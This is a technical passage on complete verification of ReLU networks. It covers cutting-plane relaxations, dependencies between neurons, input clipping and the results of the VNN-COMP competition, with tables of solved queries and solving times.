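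The other verifier was α,β-CROWN, a GPU tool built around β-CROWN. On queries that needed a search, lookahead solved 413, compared with 411 for FSB, which already looks one split ahead. Lookahead was also 15% to 24% faster on average, depending on the network.

Lookahead helps most when the search is long. With lookahead, one easy query took 2.48 seconds instead of 0.22, and almost all of that time went to trial splits. A hard query took 66 seconds instead of 538, including 7 seconds of lookahead. Davis and colleagues report solved queries and times, not subproblem counts, so the figures combine the time saved by better splits with the time spent finding them.

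### Exact constraints for one neuron

Tighter constraints can shorten a search regardless of which neurons it splits. The triangle relaxation uses only the bounds on a neuron's sum, which discards information about the individual inputs. For example, if a neuron has two inputs between 0 and 1 and the sum x₁ + x₂ − 1.5, the sum lies between −1.5 and 0.5, and the triangle relaxation limits the neuron's output y to y ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/4.

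At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, this allows an output of 0.25, although the true output is 0. The limit is also 0.25 at x₁ = x₂ = 0.5, where the sum is again −0.5. No convex relaxation can lower the limit there, because the point lies halfway between (0, 0), with output 0, and (1, 1), with output 0.5. A tighter relaxation could require y = 0 at (1, 0), because that point is a corner of the input box and does not lie between any other points in it.

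Anderson, Huchette and colleagues (2018), in *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks*, provide such a relaxation. With the binary variable a, where a = 1 means active, the upper limits for this neuron are:

- y ≤ 0.5a
- y ≤ x₁ − 0.5a
- y ≤ x₂ − 0.5a
- y ≤ x₁ + x₂ − 1.5a

The first and last are the ordinary encoding with separate bounds, and the two in the middle are new. At (1, 0), the third inequality gives y ≤ −0.5a, and since y cannot be negative, both a and y must be 0.

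In general, there is one inequality for every subset I of the neuron's inputs. If all the weights wᵢ are positive, b is the bias, and each input lies between Lᵢ and Uᵢ, the inequality is

y ≤ Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − Lᵢ(1 − a)) + (b + Σ wᵢUᵢ)a,

where the first sum covers the inputs in I and the second covers the rest. For a negative weight, Lᵢ and Uᵢ change places. Anderson and colleagues prove that this is the tightest possible relaxation of one neuron over a box of inputs. They also prove that none of the inequalities is redundant. A neuron with 50 inputs has 2⁵⁰ of them, about 10¹⁵.

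A solver can start with the ordinary encoding, solve the LP, and add only the inequalities that the solution violates, which are called cutting planes, or cuts. Each input contributes either wᵢ(xᵢ − Lᵢ(1 − a)) or wᵢUᵢa to the right-hand side, so choosing the smaller term for every input gives the most violated inequality.

For example, suppose the LP returns x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, a = 0.5 and y = 0.25. The possible terms are 1 or 0.5 for the first input and 0 or 0.5 for the second. Adding the smaller term for each input, 0.5 and 0, to ba = −0.75 gives the limit y ≤ −0.25. The solution violates this limit, so the solver adds the corresponding inequality, y ≤ x₂ − 0.5a. A neuron with 50 inputs needs only 50 such comparisons.

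Anderson and colleagues tested the cuts on 100 robustness queries about a small digit classifier. The cuts reduced the mean time from 1,233 to 174 seconds. Gurobi left 79 queries unsolved after 30 minutes with its own general-purpose cuts, and all 100 with no cuts.

On a larger classifier, they compared only the bounds available before the first split. A bound below zero would prove robustness.

| Constraints | Mean upper bound | Mean time (s) |
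|---|---|---|
| Ordinary encoding, no cuts | 302.03 | 3.08 |
| With the new cuts | 254.95 | 8.13 |
| With Gurobi's own cuts | 246.87 | 612.65 |
| With Gurobi's own cuts, stopped after 15 seconds | 290.21 | 15.00 |

The new cuts took about 2.6 times as long as the plain LP and improved the bound by 15%. Gurobi found a slightly better bound but needed 75 times as long. All these bounds are still far above zero, so proving robustness with any of them would take many splits.

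An equally tight alternative avoids the exponential number of inequalities by giving every neuron its own copy of its inputs. For the hidden layers of an aircraft network, this would require 13,055 continuous variables instead of 305. On the larger digit classifier, Gurobi could not solve even the first such LP within 30 minutes.

### The same limits without a binary variable

Many verifiers that use bound propagation have no binary variables. Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, derive the corresponding inequalities in terms of the neuron's inputs and output alone. In the two-input example, adding y ≤ 0.5a to each of the two middle inequalities cancels a and leaves

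y ≤ x₁/2 and y ≤ x₂/2.

The average of these limits is (x₁ + x₂)/4, the triangle's upper side. The two new inequalities therefore imply the triangle's upper bound, and together they are tighter. The number of inequalities can grow exponentially, but a procedure finds the most violated one in time proportional to the number of inputs.

Tjandraatmadja and colleagues added these inequalities to an LP method and to bound propagation. Both methods are incomplete, so they never split. Any image they prove robust needs no search, so the number of images proved robust is the number of searches avoided. The table gives this number for each method, with the mean time per image in brackets. Each test used the correctly classified images among the first 1,000.

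| Network | LP with triangles | LP with new inequalities | Bound propagation with new inequalities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 6 layers of 100 | 201 (50.5 s) | 429 (136.7 s) | 279 (8.7 s) |
| Digits, 9 layers of 200 | 307 (2,824.7 s) | 528 (3,450.7 s) | 392 (57.2 s) |
| Digits, small convolutional | 242 (23.1 s) | 436 (55.4 s) | 274 (5.3 s) |
| Digits, large convolutional | 743 (24.9 s) | 771 (102.0 s) | 691 (16.3 s) |
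| Colour photographs, small convolutional | 373 (38.1 s) | 398 (104.8 s) | 390 (15.3 s) |

On the first network, the new inequalities removed the need for a search on 228 more images but made the LP method 2.7 times slower. On the large convolutional network, which had undergone certified training, the gain was much smaller and the method took about four times as long. Certified training had probably left less error in the triangles for the inequalities to remove.

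Bound propagation with the new inequalities usually verified more images than exactly solving LPs with the triangle relaxation, and it took a fraction of the time. It therefore exceeded the limit that Salman and colleagues had measured with LP-ALL, while still relaxing one neuron at a time.

### Grouping a neuron's inputs

In *Partition-Based Formulations for Mixed-Integer Optimization of Trained ReLU Neural Networks*, Tsay, Thebelt and colleagues (2021) propose a compromise between the small ordinary encoding and the exact one. They divide each neuron's inputs into N groups and treat the weighted sum of each group as a single input. Using one group gives the ordinary encoding, and using one group per input gives the exact relaxation for a box.

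Splitting a neuron's 784 inputs into two groups turns it into a neuron with two inputs. This has the same effect as choosing four of the 2⁷⁸⁴ inequalities in advance. To do this, Tsay and colleagues add one variable per group and limits on each group's sum. A digit classifier with two layers of 100 neurons then needs 400 extra variables with two groups per neuron, compared with 88,400 with one group per input.

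The choice of groups affects how well the encoding performs. Suppose four inputs between 0 and 1 have weights 1, 1, 100 and 100. If a group contains one input with weight 1 and one with weight 100, its weighted sum is between 0 and 101, and these limits barely constrain the input with the small weight. Tsay and colleagues sort the weights and group similar ones. With bound tightening, random groups performed worse than the ordinary encoding.

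The table gives the number of robustness queries solved within an hour. The mean times in brackets cover only queries that all three versions solved.

| Images and network | Radius | One group | Two groups | Four groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, first network | 0.05 | 82 (198.5 s) | 92 (27.3 s) | 90 (52.4 s) |
| Digits, first network | 0.075 | 30 (632.5 s) | 52 (139.6 s) | 42 (281.6 s) |
| Photographs, second network | 0.007 | 80 (300.5 s) | 95 (85.1 s) | 68 (928.6 s) |
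| Photographs, second network | 0.01 | 40 (743.6 s) | 72 (176.4 s) | 35 (1,041.3 s) |

In the first row, solving with two groups was about seven times faster than with one. Each LP is larger with two groups, so the number of subproblems probably fell by a larger factor than the time did. But Tsay and colleagues also turned off Gurobi's own cuts for the grouped versions, which may explain part of the speed-up. With four groups, the larger LPs added more time than the grouping saved on the photographs.

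Grouping also makes bound tightening more expensive. It takes 2N + 2 linear programs per neuron, or six for two groups, instead of two.

A verifier can combine groups with the cuts of Anderson and colleagues, but adding them in every subproblem is too slow. Tsay and colleagues report that Botoeva, Kouvaros and colleagues (2020) found the best balance when they added cuts in fewer than 0.025% of subproblems.

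### When one phase forces another

The constraints above describe one neuron at a time, so they can allow combinations of phases that no input produces. Venus, a verifier by Botoeva and colleagues, looks for dependencies between neurons to rule out such combinations.

For example, take the neuron with the sum x₁ + x₂ − 1.5 and another with the sum 0.4 − x₁, where both inputs again lie between 0 and 1. If the first neuron is active, x₁ must be at least 0.5, so the second is inactive. The two can never be active together. With binary variables a₁ and a₂, a single constraint expresses this:

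a₁ + a₂ ≤ 1.

A verifier can find the dependency by using an LP to check whether any input makes both sums non-negative. This LP is exact in the first layer. In later layers it uses a relaxation, so it may miss some dependencies, but any it finds are valid.

A dependency between two neurons removes one of their four phase combinations. If 20 unstable neurons form ten separate pairs with one dependency each, the number of combinations falls from 4¹⁰, about a million, to 3¹⁰ = 59,049. Two dependencies per pair, as with h₁ and h₂, leave 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

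Chains of dependencies rule out even more combinations. Suppose 20 neurons have the sums v − 0.01, v − 0.02 and so on up to v − 0.20. If one of them is active, so are all those that subtract less from v. Only 21 of the 2²⁰ combinations remain, and splitting on the middle neuron fixes the phases of about half the others, whether it is active or inactive.

Dependencies can therefore help choose which neuron to split, as well as rule out cases. Lookahead finds many dependencies indirectly by counting the neurons that each trial split settles. BaBSR ignores them, which is consistent with its poor results on the correlated networks. The constraint between a₁ and a₂ also tightens the LP relaxation before any split, because it excludes fractional values such as a₁ = a₂ = 0.8.

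### Clipping the input box

A bound that is too weak to settle a whole subproblem may still settle part of it. *Clip-and-Verify* uses this to shrink the input box before the search continues. Suppose a property requires a positive output, the inputs x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1, and bound propagation shows that

output ≥ x₁ + x₂ − 0.8.

Every input with x₁ + x₂ > 0.8 satisfies the property, so any counterexample must have x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0.8. Since neither variable can be negative, each can be at most 0.8, and the box shrinks to 64% of its original area. *Clip-and-Verify* calls this relaxed clipping, and it takes only a few arithmetic operations per input variable and constraint.

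Splitting before clipping can remove more. If the verifier first halves the range of x₁, the left half becomes 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 0.5 and 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 0.8. In the right half, x₁ is at least 0.5, so x₂ can be at most 0.3. Together, the two boxes cover 49% of the original area.

Complete clipping applies the constraint directly to each neuron's bounds. For example, if a neuron's input sum is x₁ + x₂ − 0.9, the sum can reach 0.7 over the clipped box, so the neuron counts as unstable. With the constraint x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0.8, the sum can reach only −0.1, so the neuron is inactive.

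*Clip-and-Verify* added both methods to α,β-CROWN and tested them on three benchmarks from VNN-COMP, an annual verification competition. On all three, the verifier splits the inputs. The percentages are reductions in the number of subproblems compared with no clipping.

| Benchmark | Method | Subproblems | Reduction | Total time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of controllers (lsnc) | no clipping | 142,293,985 | | 115 |
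| | relaxed, after splitting | 66,412,652 | 53.3% | 98 |
| | complete | 5,334,421 | 96.3% | 84 |
| Aircraft networks (acasxu) | no clipping | 7,154,387 | | 281 |
| | relaxed, after splitting | 2,557,715 | 64.2% | 150 |
| | complete | 1,533,068 | 78.6% | 169 |
| Computer systems (nn4sys) | no clipping | 4,440,252 | | 1,581 |
| | relaxed, after splitting | 2,300,894 | 48.2% | 1,166 |
| | complete | 2,141,288 | 51.8% | 2,846 |

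Solving fewer subproblems did not always take less time. On the controller benchmark, complete clipping reduced the number of subproblems by a factor of 27 but the time by only 27%, because each subproblem took about 20 times as long. On nn4sys, it halved the number of subproblems but made verification 80% slower. Relaxed clipping eliminated fewer subproblems but reduced the total time on all three benchmarks.

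The extra work saved time on harder queries. For a controller that stabilises a simulated quadrotor, α,β-CROWN without clipping did not finish within three days. Relaxed clipping took 58 hours and 2.6 billion subproblems, while complete clipping took 22 hours and 1.1 billion. On a version with a larger input region, only complete clipping finished, after 29 hours.

Clipping also helped when the verifier split ReLUs, raising the number of queries that β-CROWN verified across four image benchmarks from 334 to 351. Adding clipping to BICCOS, which derives cutting planes from the branch-and-bound search, raised the number from 347 to 366.

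## Solving times on shared benchmarks

A verifier's solving time on one network does not reliably predict its time on another, so researchers compare tools on shared sets of queries. Some of these sets vary one factor at a time, which helps separate the causes of long solving times. Researchers use others to count how many queries each tool can answer within a fixed time limit on comparable hardware.

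### Changing one factor at a time

Bunel and colleagues built a set of 27 queries called PCAMNIST. The property in each query holds exactly when the network's smallest possible output, called the margin, is positive. The base network has 10 inputs, four layers of 25 ReLUs and a margin of 1,000. The researchers changed one of these values at a time and ran each solver on a single processor core for up to two hours.

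| Factor | Values tested | ReLUs in the network | Effect on solving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 5 to 784 | 100 | longer with more inputs |
| ReLUs per layer | 10 to 100 | 40 to 400 | longer in wider networks |
| Layers | 2 to 7 | 50 to 175 | no conclusion drawn |
| Margin | −10,000 to 10,000 | 100 | much longer when the margin is close to zero |

The number of ReLUs stays at 100 in two of the four tests, yet the queries range from easy to hard.

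Almost all the solvers followed the same trends, which suggested to Bunel and colleagues that hard queries are hard for any method, not just one. The exception was Gurobi with the MILP encoding, whose times varied inconsistently, perhaps because, as they suspect, it changes strategy with problem size. BaBSR, their method that scores each ReLU before splitting, was faster than Gurobi on the easier queries.

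The number of linear regions can explain only part of the slowdown from adding inputs. A layer of 25 ReLUs divides a five-dimensional input space into at most 68,406 regions, and a 25-dimensional one into at most 2²⁵, or about 34 million. Adding inputs beyond 25 doesn't raise this maximum, so any further slowdown must have other causes, likely including looser neuron bounds and larger linear programs.

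Bunel and colleagues also repeatedly shrank the input region and compared the output bounds they got by keeping the original neuron bounds with those they got by recomputing the neuron bounds for each smaller region. Recomputing gave tighter output bounds on both a shallow vehicle-collision network and a six-layer aircraft network, with a larger gain on the aircraft network. This fits the idea that relaxation errors build up from layer to layer, although the two networks also differ in ways other than depth.

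Bunel and colleagues warn against generalising from 27 networks. Most settings have only one network each, so its particular weights may affect the result.

### Queries close to the true limit

The effect of the margin also appears in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, where Ehlers tested his tool Planet on a small digit classifier. The network has only 18 ReLUs but also 48 max-pooling neurons, each of which outputs the largest of 16 values.

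The number of phase combinations is 16⁴⁸ · 2⁸ · 2¹⁰ = 2²¹⁰, since 16⁴⁸ is 2¹⁹². This is as many as in a network with 210 undecided ReLUs. The paper gives the same formula but with the result 2¹⁶². That would be correct if each max-pooling neuron had eight inputs, but the paper's total of 9,344 connections confirms that each has 16.

Ehlers used Planet to search for an image that the network classifies as a 2, with a score that exceeds every other digit's score by a required margin. Each search used the same network and the same set of allowed images.

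| Required margin | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | image found | 4 min 25 s |
| 30 | image found | 32 min 35 s |
| 35 | no answer | stopped after 4 hours |
| 50 | no such image exists | 4 min 41 s |

The largest margin any image can reach must lie between 30 and 50. Planet returned results quickly for margins well below or well above that limit, but failed for margins near it. Gurobi also found no solution at margin 35 within four hours, even with the extra constraints Planet had computed.

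The two-ReLU network from earlier shows why this happens. Its hidden neurons, h₁ and h₂, can never both be positive, but with v between −1 and 1, the triangle relaxation allows both to reach 0.5 at once. The table shows how much work it takes to decide whether both can reach a given threshold at once.

| Both neurons at least | Answer | Linear programs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | no | 1 |
| 0.4 | no | 3 |
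| 0.2 | no | 5 |
| 0 | yes | 1 |

These counts assume that the solver splits h₁ first and keeps the original bounds for h₂. At a threshold of 0.6, the relaxation alone is enough to settle the query. At 0.2, the relaxation still has a solution after the first split, so the solver has to fix both phases. At 0, every input is a solution, so the solver can stop at the first one it tries. In a larger network, each time the threshold is lowered towards the true limit, the search can grow by many more levels.

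Ehlers also tested how much noise could be added to an image of a 3 before the network classified it as a 4, keeping the pixels near the edge fixed. When each remaining pixel could change by up to 8% of the intensity range, Planet proved in 1 minute 47 seconds that the network would never classify the image as a 4. At 12%, Planet timed out after four hours.

He then replaced the limit on each pixel with a 5% limit on the difference in noise between neighbouring pixels. This allows large changes as long as they are smooth. Planet took about nine minutes to prove that the network never mistakes the 3 for a 4 under this limit, so the size of the allowed changes doesn't reliably measure difficulty either. Linear constraints between pixels add no phases to the search and can rule out many images that a box would include.

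### The best solver depends on the network

The tests of Bunel and colleagues also show how much a ranking can depend on the choice of networks.

| Test set | Best method | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft networks, 300 ReLUs | BaBSB, which splits inputs | Reluplex was the best of the older tools |
| Small networks with strongly correlated neurons | Gurobi with the MILP encoding | methods that split inputs did worst |
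| Digit classifier, 1,226 ReLUs | BaBSR | Gurobi second, ERAN third |
| Digit classifier, 4,804 ReLUs | BaBSR | ERAN second, Gurobi third |

ERAN, a tool from ETH Zurich, also solves a MILP in its complete mode, but with different relaxations and neuron bounds from the Gurobi test. ERAN did better than Gurobi on one of the two digit classifiers and worse on the other, although both classifiers have the same structure. Bunel and colleagues suggest that this could be because ERAN's bounds take longer to compute but may be tighter.

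Methods that worked on small networks often failed completely on the digit classifiers. In a preliminary test, Bunel and colleagues chose queries that Gurobi could solve within 100 seconds and gave the other methods the same limit. Planet and Reluplex solved none of them, and neither did a method that splits ReLUs and recomputes every neuron bound with an LP solver, even though it had done well on the aircraft networks.

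The correlated networks also exposed wrong answers. Every property in that set is true, but Reluplex reported counterexamples for several.

### A competition on equal-cost hardware

VNN-COMP, the annual verification competition, offers a broader comparison. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports results for seven tools on 25 benchmarks, each a set of related queries. The organisers ran every tool on rented cloud computers of equal cost. Teams could choose, for example, a machine with 64 virtual processors or one with 32 and a GPU.

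A correct answer earned 10 points and an incorrect one lost 150. Speed did not affect the score as long as the tool met the time limit. The organisers then scaled the points so that the best tool on each benchmark received 100. The ranking uses only the 16 benchmarks in the regular track, which are those that at least half of the participants voted for.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) rank 13 tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The table lists the seven tools that took part in both 2025 and 2026. The regular track in 2025 had 2,699 queries.

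| Tool | Main method | Place in 2025 | Queries answered in 2025 | Place in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | bound propagation on a GPU; a MILP solver for some small networks | 1 | 2,575 | 1 |
| NeuralSAT | clause learning with approximate bounds; an LP solver | 2 | 2,437 | 4 |
| PyRAT | zonotopes | 3 | 2,092 | 3 |
| CORA | zonotopes on a GPU | 4 | 1,872 | 6 |
| NNV | star sets | 5 | 1,101 | 5 |
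| nnenum | star sets with an LP solver | 6 | 1,596 | 11 |
| SobolBox | sampling, without a guarantee | 7 | 1,439 | 12 |

A zonotope is a star whose variables each range from −1 to 1 with no other constraints. The tool can therefore find a neuron's smallest and largest values by addition, without solving a linear program. Clause learning records which combinations of phases have led to a contradiction, so the search never tries them again.

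In 2025, the two tools based on star sets, which use linear programs to bound neurons, finished behind the tools based on bound propagation and zonotopes. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that the best tools seem to be converging on GPU-based bound propagation combined with branch and bound. None of the seven tools relied on a MILP solver alone.

LP and MILP solvers are still used, however. The 2025 winner and NeuralSAT required a Gurobi licence for some benchmarks. In both tools, the solver is one component of a larger search.

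A tool's place also depends on how many benchmarks its team entered. In 2025, nnenum ran on only 11 of the 16 regular benchmarks and scored nothing on the rest. Six new tools joined in 2026 and the set of benchmarks changed, so nnenum's lower place that year doesn't mean it became slower. One of the new tools, Vibecheck, finished second. The three tools that ran without a GPU in 2026 finished 9th, 11th and 12th.

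### The aircraft networks today

The aircraft networks have become an easy benchmark. The 2025 competition used the ten original properties and ran the first four on all 45 networks, making 186 queries with a limit of 116 seconds each. α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and nnenum answered all 186, proving the property in 139 and finding a counterexample in 47. PyRAT answered all but one. In 2017, Reluplex spent about ten days of computing time on a slightly smaller set and left five queries unanswered.

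On this benchmark, nnenum, an LP-based tool that ran without a GPU, did as well as any other tool. On the first query, nnenum took 1.4 seconds and α,β-CROWN took 8.5. Much of that difference is probably start-up time, which the organisers measured at 0.9 seconds for nnenum and 6.0 for α,β-CROWN. The networks also have only five inputs, which keeps the linear programs for a star small.

Using linear programs and star sets does not guarantee this result, though. NNV also uses star sets but answered only 59.1% of the queries. Among other differences, nnenum tries several levels of approximation before it computes anything exactly.

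### Large networks solved and small ones left open

The next table compares the share of queries that three tools answered on some of the 2025 benchmarks. A dash means the results have no entry for the tool. Sizes are given as the number of parameters (weights and biases), as in the competition report.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Queries | α,β-CROWN | nnenum | NNV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
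| VGG-16, a photograph classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 100% | 83.3% | 5.6% |
| Lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 | 100% | 56.2% | 53.1% |
| Tiny ImageNet photographs | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 87.5% | – | 0.5% |
| Digits and small photographs (CORA) | 575,000 or 1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 180 | 85.0% | 12.8% | 42.2% |
| Networks with destabilised ReLUs | 13,000 to 625,000 | 5 to about 3,000 | 220 | 77.7% | 10.9% | 1.8% |
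| Aircraft networks | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% | 100% | 59.1% |
| Encoded logic formulas | 100 to 35,000 | 2 to 100 | 100 | 100% | 44.0% | 18.0% |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 100% | 90.4% | 32.2% |
| Controller stability | 275 | 6 | 80 | 100% | – | – |

VGG-16 is the largest network in the competition. The standard version has about 13.6 million ReLUs, more than 100 times as many as the largest network that Tjeng and colleagues verified. α,β-CROWN answered all 18 queries about VGG-16, proving 17 properties and finding one counterexample.

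These queries allow changes to anywhere from one pixel to all 150,528. If only one pixel can change, most neurons probably keep the same phase. That would explain why nnenum answered 15 of the 18 queries with linear programs on processors alone, but only 23 of 180 on the far smaller CORA networks.

The lattice networks are also easier to verify than their parameter count suggests. They have up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, and many of the weights are zero. Five of the seven tools answered every query.

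The CORA networks have seven layers of 250 ReLUs, or 1,750 in total. α,β-CROWN did not resolve 27 of the 180 queries, even though in 2017 Tjeng and colleagues had resolved every query about a digit classifier with 4,804 ReLUs. That classifier had undergone certified training, whereas some of the CORA networks had only standard training. The CORA team also deliberately chose a short time limit.

α,β-CROWN answered 95.4% of the queries in the regular track. The 124 it left open all concern image classifiers, with 71 from CIFAR-100 (a set of small colour photographs), 27 from the CORA benchmark, 25 from Tiny ImageNet and one from a set of indoor scenes. The tool answered every query on the benchmarks with few inputs, including those whose input set covers the whole state space of a controller.

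The smallest network in the table has 275 parameters, yet α,β-CROWN is the only tool listed for it. Even a tiny network can need a very large search. In the earlier clipping experiments, a controller-stability benchmark required 142 million subproblems.

### Networks built to be difficult

Two of these benchmarks contain networks that researchers designed to be hard to verify. The networks that encode logic formulas are built with the same kind of construction as the proof that reachability is NP-complete. Each represents a random 3SAT formula with up to 100 variables and 500 clauses, using up to 700 ReLUs. Half of the formulas have a solution.

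α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and CORA answered all 100 queries correctly. The other tools had much more trouble with formulas that have no solution:

| Tool | Solutions found (of 50) | Absence of a solution proved (of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and CORA | 50 | 50 |
| PyRAT | 50 | 9 |
| nnenum | 35 | 9 |
| NNV | 16 | 2 |

The destabilised networks come from Relusplitter, a program that rewrites a network so that it computes the same function with more unstable neurons. One way to do this is to replace an always-active neuron, whose output equals its sum x, with

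max(x − 1, 0) − max(1 − x, 0) + 1.

This expression equals x for every value of x. But if x can be above or below 1, it contains two unstable ReLUs where the original neuron was stable.

Relusplitter starts from four earlier benchmarks, including the aircraft networks, and allows three times as long for the rewritten versions. The best tool answered 77.7% of the queries. This figure does not isolate the effect of the extra unstable neurons, because the benchmark mixes original and rewritten networks, and aircraft networks with image classifiers. The construction does show that two networks with identical behaviour can differ in how hard they are to verify.

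### Incorrect answers in the results

The share of queries a tool answers is useful only if the answers are correct. On CIFAR-100, NNV reported that the property held for 190 of the 200 queries, while α,β-CROWN reported counterexamples for 29. These add up to 219, so the tools gave contradictory answers on at least 19 queries.

The organisers scored the competition in two ways. When they required a counterexample to violate the property exactly on their own computers, NNV had no penalties and came first on this benchmark. When they allowed a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, it had 19 penalties and came last. NNV includes a method for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain the incorrect answers. Its 95% is therefore not comparable with the 64.5% for α,β-CROWN.

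Another benchmark, SoundnessBench, contains 50 queries with hidden counterexamples, so any report that a property holds is wrong. α,β-CROWN found all 50. NeuralSAT found 30 but wrongly reported that the property held for 12 of the others, and CORA made the same error on 18 queries. The team behind α,β-CROWN proposed this benchmark, which may have given its tool an advantage.

Some disagreements come from rounding. Kaulen and colleagues found that the same input could violate a property on one computer but not on another. For 2026, Ladner and colleagues tightened the rules so that a counterexample must lie exactly within the input set. If its output violates the property only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the tool still earns full points, but the organisers do not penalise tools that gave the opposite answer. They acknowledge that details of the arithmetic can still change how queries extremely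 close to the boundary are classified.

### How benchmark choices affect the results

Participants propose the benchmarks and vote on which ones enter the regular track. The team behind α,β-CROWN proposed or helped propose at least seven of the 25 benchmarks in 2025. Its CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet queries exclude images that a basic version of bound propagation could verify. Verifiers therefore probably answer a smaller share of these queries than they would on randomly chosen images.

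Teams also adapt their tools to the benchmarks. They set the parameters before the organisers release the final queries, but they already know the networks and the type of property. NNV's developers say they tailor their approach to each benchmark, and PyRAT can use different methods for different benchmarks. NeuralSAT's team says its tool needs no tuning. A user with a new network might not find the best settings at the first attempt, so some tools would probably perform worse without adjustment than they do in the competition.

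Under the scoring with a small tolerance, α,β-CROWN led or tied for the lead on all 16 regular benchmarks in 2025. Several tools tied on the easier benchmarks. α,β-CROWN was the strongest tool by number of correct answers, but not necessarily the fastest, because the score does not include solving time.

### Time limits and the growth curve

In the competition, the time limits for all queries in a benchmark can add up to at most six hours, so the limit for each query depends partly on how many queries there are. The 186 aircraft queries, at 116 seconds each, total just under six hours, and the 1,080 sentence queries, at 20 seconds each, total exactly six. If a benchmark contained fewer queries, each could have a longer limit, and a tool might answer a larger share.

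A time limit also hides how quickly the difficulty grows. Suppose a query takes one second and each additional unstable neuron doubles the time. With seven more unstable neurons, the query would take 128 seconds, just above the limit for the aircraft networks. With thirty more instead of seven, it would take about 34 years. Both queries would appear in the results as unanswered.

Estimating how solving time grows with network size requires comparable queries on networks of several sizes, with enough time for most of them to finish. The lattice networks come in eight sizes, but the leading tools answered every query about them, so the share answered can't be used to measure growth. The PCAMNIST queries have only one network for most settings, so they offer little basis for comparing sizes.

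Bunel and colleagues write that LP solving time increased exponentially with network size. On their digit classifiers, one linear program took 0.17 seconds with 1,226 ReLUs. For 4,804 ReLUs, they give more than 2 seconds in one place and more than 5 in another. If the true times are close to these figures, solving time grew roughly as the number of ReLUs raised to a power between 1.8 and 2.5. An exponential curve would fit equally well, because there are only two data points.
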